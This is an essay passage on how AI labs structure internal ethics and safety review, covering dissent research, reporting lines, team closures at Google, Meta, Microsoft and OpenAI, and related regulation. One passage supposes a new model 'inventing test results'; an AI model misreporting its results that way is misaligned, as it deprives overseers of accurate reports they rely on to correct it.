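If everyone agrees, a committee can ask one member to argue the other side. The Catholic Church had an official "devil's advocate" from 1587 to 1983, whose job was to argue against making someone a saint.

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments in which she compared assigned critics with people who really disagreed. In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. The researchers had written all the messages that participants received. In some groups, one member seemed to want a much higher sum than everyone else. In others, that member sent the same arguments, but participants knew that the experimenter had asked the member to make them.

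Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts. Those who had faced a real dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for what they already believed, even though the method is meant to make people question their views.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who kept her own opinion to herself, one known to disagree with what she was arguing, and one known to believe it. After discussing a management problem, participants suggested as many solutions as they could. Those who had heard the real dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who had heard any of the devil's advocates. It made no difference whether the devil's advocate believed her own arguments. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently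 to someone playing a role, partly because they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

Neither experiment measured whether anyone made a better decision, but other studies have. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found groups did better with a devil's advocate than when they relied on expert advice without conflict. The findings are compatible, because an assigned critic can be worse than someone who really disagrees and still be better than having no critic.

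An experiment with 201 employees and managers supports this ranking. Groups tend to look for information that confirms what they already favour. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) found that including people who actually disagreed did more to prevent this than appointing a devil's advocate did.

A lab should therefore first look for someone who really objects, inside the company or outside it. After the Church abolished its devil's advocate, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. It heard him out and decided his argument was irrelevant. An AI lab could likewise invite one of its public critics, although it would have to share confidential details, and a critic who never wins might reasonably stop coming. In routine cases where nobody objects, using a devil's advocate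 takes only a few minutes.

### Who feels free to object

All of these procedures depend on people being willing to object. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (*Power and Play*, 2024) studied this willingness in teams that already discussed AI ethics together. They use "license to critique" to mean people's sense that they are allowed to raise a concern, including one that the company's standards do not list.

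The study had 16 participants in four teams, three from two large companies and one from an activist group. One of the company teams evaluated products for ethical problems, much as reviewers do. Each team spent 90 minutes playing a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?*. Players combine a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or a swarm of locusts, and discuss what might happen. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players separately and asked how the game compared with discussions at work.

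The company employees described many limits at work. Colleagues dismissed concerns as "edge cases" or out of scope, and moved quickly to problems that had a technical fix. One employee said that when someone raised the climate impact of large language models, colleagues replied that they had been told to use the models. Another, from the team that evaluated products, loved dystopian fiction but would not raise its ideas in an ethics review because they would not seem applicable.

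Rank also affected who spoke up. Several people said they spoke more freely in the game because their manager was absent or because nothing they said could affect their pay. A woman without an engineering background said she doubted herself when an experienced engineer said something she thought was wrong: "he's an engineer, and he's been here 20 years, maybe I'm wrong". She had been told that she was "too negative at work", and now raised only the objections she felt most strongly about. Participants also mentioned a young colleague who hardly spoke and senior professors whom nobody contradicted.

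The team that evaluated products was the only one to play with its manager, and its members said they could speak freely. That is encouraging, but the team had three people, so the manager could easily have identified anyone who said otherwise.

In one game, a card reading "random crashes" led a man to tell his colleagues that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. None of them had known, even though they often discussed safety together. A committee can easily miss such relevant experience if it only asks about the document under review.

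But participants doubted that people would be as open in a real review. One said that people became defensive as soon as the conversation turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues conclude that games are unlikely to change products directly, though they may help people find colleagues who share their concerns. A premortem may have the same problem, since it is about the team's own project.

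The study relied on what 16 people said about their past meetings, and other teams had been reluctant to give the researchers access. Widder and colleagues caution against applying the results directly elsewhere. The results do not show how often rank changes a decision, but they are a good reason to have junior members speak first and executives last, which is easy to do.

Technology may help less than it seems. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", with an AI system in the group chat. In one version, the system regularly posted its own counterarguments, and people were more satisfied and found the atmosphere better. In another, the junior could also send the system a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors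 then took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Perhaps they were discouraged when colleagues dismissed their arguments as the AI's.

An AI devil's advocate may at least make a human dissenter feel less alone. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a participant in a junior role who had discussed a decision with one present said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". However, Lee and colleagues assigned the junior and senior ranks at random for one experiment, so no senior could damage a junior's career.

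### When the disagreement is about values

Suppose the specialist explains the score of 9 and a further test confirms it. All five reviewers now agree that the biology model would make a serious attack slightly more likely and also speed up vaccine research. Three want to release the model and two do not. Another round of anonymous scores will not help, because the reviewers no longer disagree about the facts.

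Attaching conditions to a project can sometimes resolve a disagreement. For example, both sides may be able to accept limiting access to established research institutes for the first six months, which keeps much of the benefit and lowers the risk. Conditions are less useful when someone objects to the project itself. A reviewer who thinks it is wrong for a chatbot to imitate dead relatives will not change their mind because the lab restricts when people can use it.

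Delay makes sense if the lab expects to learn something from it. Suppose a two-week test costs $1 million and, if a problem exists, would prevent $50 million of harm to the lab and everyone else. The test is worthwhile if the chance of a problem is more than 2%. But if the reviewers are unlikely to learn more, postponing the decision gives people who oppose the proposal what they want without anyone having to justify it. A delay should therefore come with a question to answer and an end date.

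If the two reviewers still object, they should write down their reasons themselves rather than leave it to a chair who may have voted the other way. They should also record what they expect to happen, so the lab can check it later. Over several years, a lab could learn whether its dissenters tend to be right.

Written dissent can hurt the company if it leaks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) held premortems in government only in a trusted group and "without a written record", partly because they feared that news of one could reach the press or Congress and undermine support for the plan. A lab could do the same in the early stage, when people are imagining failures that may never happen. It could still record any objections that remain when the committee makes its recommendation, because without any record an executive could later say that nobody warned them.

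Finally, somebody has to make the decision. Labs differ in who this is, but the committee should know before the meeting, and it should not be the head of the project. If the person deciding overrules the dissenters, they should write down why. This won't resolve a disagreement about values, but the reviewers will at least know that someone considered their reasons.

### The case against heavy procedure

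A lab that used all these procedures for every case would get little done. If five reviewers each spend half an hour writing and then meet for an hour, a case takes seven and a half hours of staff time, not counting the time spent preparing documents. For the 300 sensitive cases that Microsoft received in 2023, that would be 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Delay can also harm people outside the company, such as patients waiting for a useful medical tool.

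A committee can save the full procedure for cases that are serious, hard to reverse or already in dispute. Written scores can help identify which cases need it. If five people independently give a project a 2 and nobody mentions an unusual fact, the committee can probably skip the meeting. Their agreement could still come from a shared bias, so the committee should discuss a few such cases, chosen at random.

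Procedure can also make a plan worse. Miller and Rosenblum worried that participants would weaken a plan or prolong the process in a futile effort to remove every risk, and they noted that a plan with very little risk may also achieve very little. A committee that asks only what could go wrong will always find something, so it should also have to examine the harm from not releasing a product, with the same scrutiny.

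Extra steps also make it easier to spread the blame. A specialist may raise an issue, a committee discuss it and an organiser average the scores, without anyone being responsible for the decision to release the model. Naming one person to make the decision avoids much of this problem. Marcoci and colleagues also suggest that journals could reveal reviewers' identities at the end of an anonymous process. In a lab, this would make reviewers answerable for careless scores, but would also expose a junior reviewer who had contradicted an executive. A compromise would be to show the names only to someone outside the project's management chain.

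Companies also tend to keep procedures long after everyone has forgotten what they were for. A lab can check its records to see which steps are worth the time. If premortems in the last 30 cases revealed no risks that weren't already in the written notes, the committee can stop holding them.

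## Where in the company should reviewers sit, and how independent are they?

Even in a meeting with good rules, a reviewer may hesitate to contradict the person who decides on their next promotion. How often this happens depends partly on the reporting line, the chain of managers who control a team's budget, staffing and promotions. A lab can place its reviewers in the division that builds the models or in a separate one, such as compliance, legal or public policy.

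Reviewers who work beside the builders hear about problems early. An engineer might mention over lunch that a new model has started inventing test results, weeks before anyone fills in a form. The reviewers can then ask for changes while they are still easy to make. But the division head who sets the reviewers' pay also wants to launch on time. It is also harder for reviewers to write a damning assessment of people they work beside.

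Reviewers in a separate unit have less to lose by objecting. They also know less, because they depend on what the builders send them, and builders who see them as outsiders may send the minimum. By the time they hear of a problem, the company may already have announced the launch date.

Neither arrangement is obviously better, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose reviewers inside the division learn of 80% of serious problems in time but press their objections in only half of those cases, or 40% of all serious problems. A separate unit that learns of 40% in time and presses its objections in 90% of those cases does so for 36% of all serious problems. If the lab guarantees the separate unit better access, so that it learns of 60%, that figure rises to 54%. If the lab instead keeps both groups as they were, and their failures are unrelated, at least one group presses its objections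 for about 62%.

That last figure is optimistic, because two groups that answer to the same executive will probably keep quiet about the same problems, much as colleagues who read the same test report make the same mistakes.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide the control of risk into "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, published a well-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The people who take risks in their daily work are the first line, and they have to manage those risks themselves. Specialists in risk and compliance form the second line, which advises, monitors and challenges the first. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether everyone else is doing their job. They answer to the board, so that executives can't easily suppress their findings.

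Schuett, whose work on ethics boards came up earlier, suggests ways for AI companies to adopt the model in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. For a model that might help someone make a toxin, the division of work could look like this:

| Line | Who in a lab | What they do about the toxin risk |
|---|---|---|
| First | Researchers, engineers, product staff | Build a filter, test it and fix what fails |
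| Second | Reviewers, risk and compliance staff | Say how much evidence is enough, and question the tests |
| Third | Internal auditors | Check later that the review took place and that the reviewers saw the failed tests |

Reviewers belong mostly in the second line, but they often do first-line work because a good reviewer helps the project team find a solution. But a reviewer who suggested a filter, for example, is not the best person to judge whether it works, so a colleague should do that part of the review.

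Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes making AI reviews part of the company's general risk management system, which also covers areas such as legal compliance, and says the system supports "first-line reviews" of AI issues. This lets Google review far more projects than a small central team could, and it means the people closest to a product do more of the checking.

Labs rarely describe a third line, or audit, for their ethics and safety reviews. Meta's audits of automated decisions come fairly close, but Meta has not published the results. An audit would take little work compared with the reviews themselves. An auditor could pick 20 releases a year, read the assessments, and ask the engineers what they knew at the time. The auditor would only need to check whether the reviewers had the facts and whether anyone ignored their conditions, not whether each release was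 ethical.

A shareholder proposal published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) asked Alphabet's board to make its audit committee explicitly responsible for overseeing AI and checking that managers fully apply the AI Principles. The committee's charter already mentioned privacy, security and human rights. Outside shareholders can't force such a change, because Alphabet's founders control most of the votes.

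Outsiders can do some of the auditors' work. Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments of the model from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. Staff at these organisations don't depend on a Google manager for promotion, although a commercial evaluator may hope for another contract. But they test the model, and would not normally find out that a reviewer had objected to its release.

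In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. A lab that copied the whole structure could still have the same problem, since its engineers and product managers usually have more status than its reviewers.

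### Google, from 2018 to 2024

Google has had both central and divisional reviewers. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, the company published its AI Principles and set up a central Responsible Innovation team. The team's purpose was to hold the rest of Google accountable to the principles, according to Wu's *Hear what Google’s first Responsible Innovation intern learned* (2022). Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* also mentions review committees inside Cloud and Health.

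A separate group in Google's research division studied AI ethics, and its history shows the risk of having reviewers report to the people whose work they criticise. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the group, wrote a paper with colleagues inside and outside Google about the dangers of large language models, such as their energy use and the biases they absorb from training data. In late 2020 managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru says Google fired her.

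Jeff Dean, who ran the research division, told staff that the paper left out relevant research and that the group had submitted it too late for proper internal review. Even if he was right about both, he was judging criticism of a technology that his own division was developing. Gebru's group did research rather than launch reviews, but a reviewer in the same position would also have their criticism judged by someone with a stake in the technology.

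In February 2021 Google centralised its responsible AI teams, as Grant and Bass reported in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (2021). The next day it fired Margaret Mitchell, the group's other leader, saying she had broken its security rules by copying confidential files.

Meanwhile, the Responsible Innovation team was growing, and in 2022 Google moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, which covers the whole company. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) presents this as a sign of maturity, and the move does put the team clearly in the second line, away from any one product. The same report describes 423 volunteer advisers in 98 offices, up from 75 a year earlier, who tested products and looked for possible harms. They could spend up to a fifth of their working hours on this if their managers approved. Using volunteers is a cheap way to get advice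 from people in many countries, but it has the same weakness as a volunteer review board.

The number of AI Principles reviews at Google more than doubled in 2023, to over 500. It isn't clear how many of the teams could choose whether to be reviewed. Google stated in its report for that year that it reviewed all generative AI projects, but most teams did not have to consult the central team, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Perhaps generative AI was an exception, or some teams went through a review without asking the central team's advice.

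A voluntary review will mostly attract teams that already care. In one example from Google's 2022 report, researchers who wanted to reduce gender bias in translation asked for a review of their new dataset and for fairness testing.

According to reports in January 2024, Google had broken up the central team. Its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left the role, and 90% of the staff moved to the trust and safety team in the global affairs division. Digital Watch reported that employees doubted whether Google would keep its promises, and that the future of the reviews was uncertain. Google said the work would continue, and that the change put it at the centre of the company's trust and safety efforts.

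Three months later Google moved another group in the opposite direction. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told employees that the responsible AI teams in the research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had gone to trust and safety, where the company was investing more in testing. This left one group near the model builders and another near the policy staff. The arrangement is quite sensible if the two groups talk to each other, since models and products raise different problems.

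### The move to global affairs

The arrangement lasted a little over two years. On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind day to day and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who co-wrote the account of AlphaFold's release, took over and now reports to Pichai. He leads Gemini development, frontier research and the Gemini app.

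Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence from the rest of Google. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". The announcement to staff did not mention the people working on responsibility.

Later that month, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had seen an internal email, reported that Google would move about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The move was due in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team tests models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on people.

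Some of the staff objected. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's report, they feared that their research would become less independent. They also feared that they would see less of what the Gemini developers were doing and so might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused.

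Google answered that many of its teams work on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams "closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products. This argument has some merit, since most of the old Responsible Innovation team had moved to the same division in 2024, and a combined team can avoid repeating tests and apply the same standards across the company. But Google did not address the staff's main worry. In 2024 Pichai thought it important for responsible AI teams to be close to the models, and the models have since become more capable and harder to understand from outside.

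Global affairs is also an awkward place for safety reviewers. Suppose the company's lobbyists are telling a government that new restrictions on AI are unnecessary, and a reviewer in the same division finds that the next model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent. The head of the division may sincerely want to fix the problem but still prefer a less vivid report. But the head of global affairs, unlike Kavukcuoglu, doesn't have to ship Gemini on time. The team has exchanged one conflict of interest for another and may also have lost some of its access.

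The staff objected before the move, so their objections were predictions, and outsiders can't yet check whether they came true. The press accounts also all rely on the Journal's reporting. Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), for instance, credits Woo's report and adds no new reporting. These accounts mention tests and research but don't make clear whether the staff who prepare cases for the Responsibility and Safety Council moved too.

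Google could settle much of this by writing down what the reviewers are entitled to see. The rule might guarantee them access to every new Gemini model at least four weeks before release, along with the developers' test results, and require a senior executive to explain any exception to the board. A written rule would probably survive the next reorganisation better than access that depends on sitting near the engineers.

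### Closures at Meta and Microsoft

In September 2022, Meta closed its responsible innovation team, which Zvika Krieger had led. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had also split up its Responsible AI team, founded in 2019 to work on problems such as unfairness in the company's systems. Most of its members joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to the group that runs the AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

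Putting Meta's reviewers under product managers could have brought them closer to decisions that mattered. According to Business Insider, the old team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other parts of Meta before acting on its ideas. A central team's independence is of little use if nobody has to listen to it. But reviewers who work for a product manager may spend their time on whatever the product needs that month, and nobody outside the product group is responsible for noticing if they do.

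Microsoft made the opposite choice in March 2023, when it laid off its ethics and society team, according to the newsletter Platformer. The company kept its central Office of Responsible AI. The ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven when it closed. It had worked directly with product designers, and former members told Platformer that they had helped the designers work out what Microsoft's principles meant for an actual product.

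Platformer also obtained a recording of an earlier meeting, at which an executive said Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. A company under pressure to launch may close a central team because it seems remote from the products, or an embedded one because it seems to duplicate the central office.

### OpenAI's disbanded teams and its head of ethics

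OpenAI has closed several teams that worked on the risks of its most advanced systems. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, when both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune at the time that it had never received the promised computing power.

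A team may be free to choose its questions and still achieve little if another part of the company controls what it needs to answer them. Researchers may need computing power, while reviewers usually need information or the time of an engineer who can explain a test.

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time. He said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, which suggests that even a senior adviser on good terms with the company felt constrained. Early in 2026 OpenAI disbanded a third team, on "mission alignment", and made its head, Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist.

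In July, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also left during a reorganisation that brought safety and research staff closer together. OpenAI said safety work needed a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches (The Free Press Journal, 2026). Achiam left the same month after nearly nine years and said there was no single reason.

OpenAI moved safety staff towards its researchers weeks before Google moved its responsibility team away from Google DeepMind. Both companies said the change would make safety work more influential. They could both be right, because they are organised differently, but such claims are easy to make, so they don't count as evidence for either arrangement.

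Chloé Bakalar spent six years at Meta, where she set up AI ethics programmes for products such as Instagram, before OpenAI hired her in August 2025 to lead its work on AI ethics. There she worked mainly on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and whether machines could be conscious. She left in July 2026 without any public announcement. A person familiar with the role told the Financial Times that she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and had not been replaced (*OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*).

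OpenAI's spokesperson said that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI", and that several research teams build ethical considerations into the models. Bakalar had likewise said at a conference that ethics is everyone's responsibility and that an AI developer should never have "just one person who serves as the moral centre".

Bakalar, though, was objecting to companies that leave ethics to a single employee, which is a reason to have more than one ethicist rather than none. She described her own job as leading the work. If ethics is a small part of 50 people's jobs, each of them can reasonably assume that somebody else has thought about, say, lonely users becoming too attached to a chatbot. That question would not normally reach OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which examines catastrophic risks. Two or three full-time ethicists working with the research teams would have met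 both Bakalar's objection and the company's.

One ethicist could not have reviewed all of OpenAI's work, so closing the post may have changed little. Bakalar declined to comment, and her reasons for leaving are not public.

### What a departure can show

When safety staff left OpenAI, people in other roles were leaving too, so a resignation wasn't necessarily a judgment on the company's ethics. Fortune (2026) lists the heads of enterprise sales and applications among those who had recently left, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes the safety exits alongside a wider change of executives. Outsiders can't tell whether safety staff are unusually likely to leave without knowing how many reviewers and how many other staff leave in a normal year.

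People who do explain themselves may have good reasons to leave things out. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay that refers to Google's dealings with the Pentagon, omits some supporting material because the writer avoided quoting private conversations without permission. The essay includes a warning to readers: "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly."

Some reviewers may also have money at stake. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the promise. Until then, a former reviewer's silence was not evidence that they had been satisfied.

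A team's closure is better evidence than a resignation because the company decided on it. Even then, what happened to the team's duties matters more than whether the team still exists. A lab that closes a team of ten may lose very little if it still requires the same reviews, gives them to people with enough time and lets those people object. The companies discussed here have rarely published enough detail for anyone to check whether this happened.

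### Incentives and personal risk

Two interview studies describe what it was like to work in AI ethics at technology companies before the latest reorganisations. Because they predate those changes and cover a range of jobs, they indicate the pressures on reviewers but don't show how labs treat them now.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Many of the organisations acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad press, and it was often unclear who was accountable for the work. Performance measures were a common problem. A company can easily count launches and users but has no obvious way to count the harms it prevented, so someone who spends six months preventing one may have little to show at their annual appraisal.

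The researchers also held a workshop, where participants recommended letting people at many levels veto an AI system, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees and board members. A reviewer's position in the company would then matter less, since no single manager could block every objection. But it would also let many people stop a project, so a right to escalate seems more workable for most cases.

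In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches and to express ethical problems in the numbers that managers used to set goals.

Frequent reorganisation was the other main obstacle. People in these jobs often had little formal power and relied on knowing whom to ask. When a company reshuffled its teams, they lost their contacts and the knowledge that went with them. If a reviewer needs six months to win the trust of a model team, and the company reorganises every two years, the reviewer spends a quarter of the time rebuilding trust. Google's many reorganisations may have set reviewers back in this way, whatever the merits of each one.

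These workers took on the risk personally because the companies gave them so little support. Raising a concern used up goodwill with colleagues and could damage their careers. The researchers found that the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. This affects the quality of reviews as well as fairness, because a lab may hire someone partly to notice problems their colleagues miss, and then make it especially risky for them to mention one.

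One of the four researchers, Andrew Smart, worked at Google, which probably helped the team understand how such companies operate. But neither study can show how common the problems were. People frustrated with their employer may be more willing to give an interview, while those most afraid of retaliation may refuse.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to regulate how AI companies organise this work. In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help companies comply with its AI Act. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused.

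The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and to "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Its rules on responsibility resemble the three lines. Companies must make clear who oversees these risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. At least one senior executive must be in charge of the support and monitoring, and can't also be responsible for research or product development.

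Kavukcuoglu could therefore not fill that role at Google, but an executive in global affairs probably could. The code also requires companies to give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. If the move has cut the team off from the Gemini developers, as its members feared, Google could meet the rule about who is in charge but not the one about resources.

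The code also asks companies to promote a healthy "risk culture", for example by giving staff who assess risks enough independence, letting people challenge decisions, telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliating against anyone who reports a systemic risk to the authorities. It is much easier for a regulator to check whether workers were told about the policy than whether a junior reviewer felt able to contradict a vice president.

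California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific about structure. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows its own procedures, but the company can choose where its reviewers sit and whom they report to.

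The law is more detailed about whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of this kind, or that it has broken the law. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and must tell the authorities or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

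The quarterly reports could help a reviewer whose manager is the problem, because a concern can reach the board without that manager's approval. Anonymity will be less reliable, since in a small team an executive could often guess who had complained.

These protections would probably not cover a reviewer who objects to a chatbot that imitates dead relatives, because its likely harms fall far short of 50 deaths. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but the chatbot may be legal. Reviewers therefore have the least legal protection when they object to something legal, and those are the cases that lawyers and compliance staff leave to them.

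## Does review change what labs build and release?

Review has an effect only when a lab stops, delays, narrows or redesigns a project that would otherwise have gone ahead as planned. Giving reviewers a sensible reporting line and good legal protection doesn't guarantee an effect. It is hard to establish whether review has changed a project, because nobody can observe the same project both with and without it.

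Suppose a lab reviews 200 projects in a year and 30 of them change afterwards. Perhaps 20 of those would have changed anyway, because engineers fix faults and managers lose interest for reasons unrelated to review. Review then made a difference to ten projects. But if other teams dropped five ideas because they expected the reviewers to object, the total is 15, including five that don't appear in any record.

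The number of reviews doesn't show whether review changes what labs build and release. Google reported more than 500 reviews in 2023, and Microsoft's central office had received more than 900 sensitive cases by 2024, but these figures measure workload. A committee could report 500 reviews whether it improved every project or approved every one unchanged. Even a count of refusals can mislead, since a committee may mostly refuse projects that managers already wanted to drop. Changes can also be for the worse, as when a lab holds back a useful medical tool for no good reason.

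### What 161 studies of practitioners found

The broadest survey of the evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, which Wesley Deng and eight colleagues completed in August 2026. They looked for peer-reviewed studies published from 2018 to August 2025 in which researchers worked directly with people in industry. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched several databases, followed citations until they found nothing new, and ended with 161 studies. Interviews were by far the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants.

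The studies show growing awareness of AI ethics. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers often met developers who did not think fairness or transparency was relevant to their work, but later studies report fewer of them. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence than comparing two different samples, though the interviewees could still have been repeating what their employers had started to say.

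The work has also become more routine. In the early studies, developers discovered biases by accident or discussed them in casual conversation. Later studies describe teams with regular procedures for testing fairness, and some practitioners whose performance targets include good documentation.

However, more than 120 of the papers report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training they need, and more than 120 mention a lack of organisational support. Poor training can make a routine harmful. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Their company would have had a record of fairness testing even though the testing had not made the model any fairer.

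Nearly all this evidence comes from practitioners' own accounts, which is its main limitation for judging whether review changes what labs build and release. A team can sincerely report that it takes ethics more seriously and still release the same product. Only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments.

The studies also leave large gaps. About 80% included participants from the United States, although another passage in the review gives the American share as 38%, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Most studies looked at older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Five of these nine researchers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. They know the field well, but they are partly assessing their own work and that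 of their employer's industry.

### Review as a condition of funding at Stanford

In 2020 Stanford University set up an Ethics and Society Review, a panel of professors who consider harms to society that the university's research ethics committee does not cover. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year.

Researchers applying for a grant from the university's AI institute had to include a statement, usually a page or more, on their project's risks and how they would address them. The institute first chose the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two panel members from different fields then read each one and rated their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying cases. The panel either passed a project or asked the researchers to respond. The institute still made the final funding decision, but it released no money until the process was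 complete.

This design avoids two common weaknesses of review. Everyone who wants the funding has to take part, including people who think ethics has nothing to do with them, and they get advice before the research starts.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the teams behind all six large proposals and ten of the small ones to respond, and eventually supported all 41. One team that was building AI tutors promised to design them for use with a teacher in the room, so that schools would be less likely to replace teachers with them. Another team wanted to measure stress at work, and the panel asked how its design would stop oppressive employers and governments from misusing the technology. The researchers promised to explain the importance of the technology's privacy features in all their papers. The panel accepted this, although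 such explanations seem unlikely to dissuade an oppressive employer.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said the review process had influenced their project's design. If the process influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't reply, the share of all 35 projects it influenced would fall below 40%.

The effect looked smaller in interviews with 16 of the researchers, where only four could name something concrete they had changed. One of them, who was working on technology for buildings, was thinking of making privacy the main research question. Six others had barely started their research and expected the process to influence it later. Five saw no change, and the last had already collected the data the panel was worried about.

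Bernstein and colleagues did not know what the researchers would have done without the panel. A few participants had applied for the grant partly because it came with a review, and they were probably easier to influence than most.

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), which awards the grants. In the panel's records, 80% of the institute's projects raised a risk of bias and 61% a risk of deliberate misuse. One team was developing software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that somebody could use the software to find poisons. They consulted policymakers and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel, which began work on a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

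That is a good example of a question asked at the right time. But these figures come from a letter encouraging the National Science Foundation, a major American research funder, to adopt something similar. The letter describes the risks that came up and how a few teams responded, but doesn't include the number of projects that changed.

Stanford's results don't transfer easily to a company. A lab has more power over its staff than a funder has over professors, who can look for money elsewhere. But Stanford's panel had no product to launch or competitors to beat, while a company that delays a model by a month can lose customers.

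### Reported changes and measured ones

People who say a review influenced them may only be saying so out of politeness, or may remember an interesting conversation better than what they did afterwards. Comparing the work before and after the review is more reliable.

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied whether authors dealt with ethical concerns that reviewers had flagged in papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference. ICLR publishes all its submissions and reviews, even for papers it rejects, and reviewers can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. The researchers found 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to a later public version and read both versions.

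| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as the data or the tests | 5 | 1% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |

Only 17% changed the research itself. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. They found that authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version, after the conference had rejected the paper and those reviewers no longer had any influence over it.

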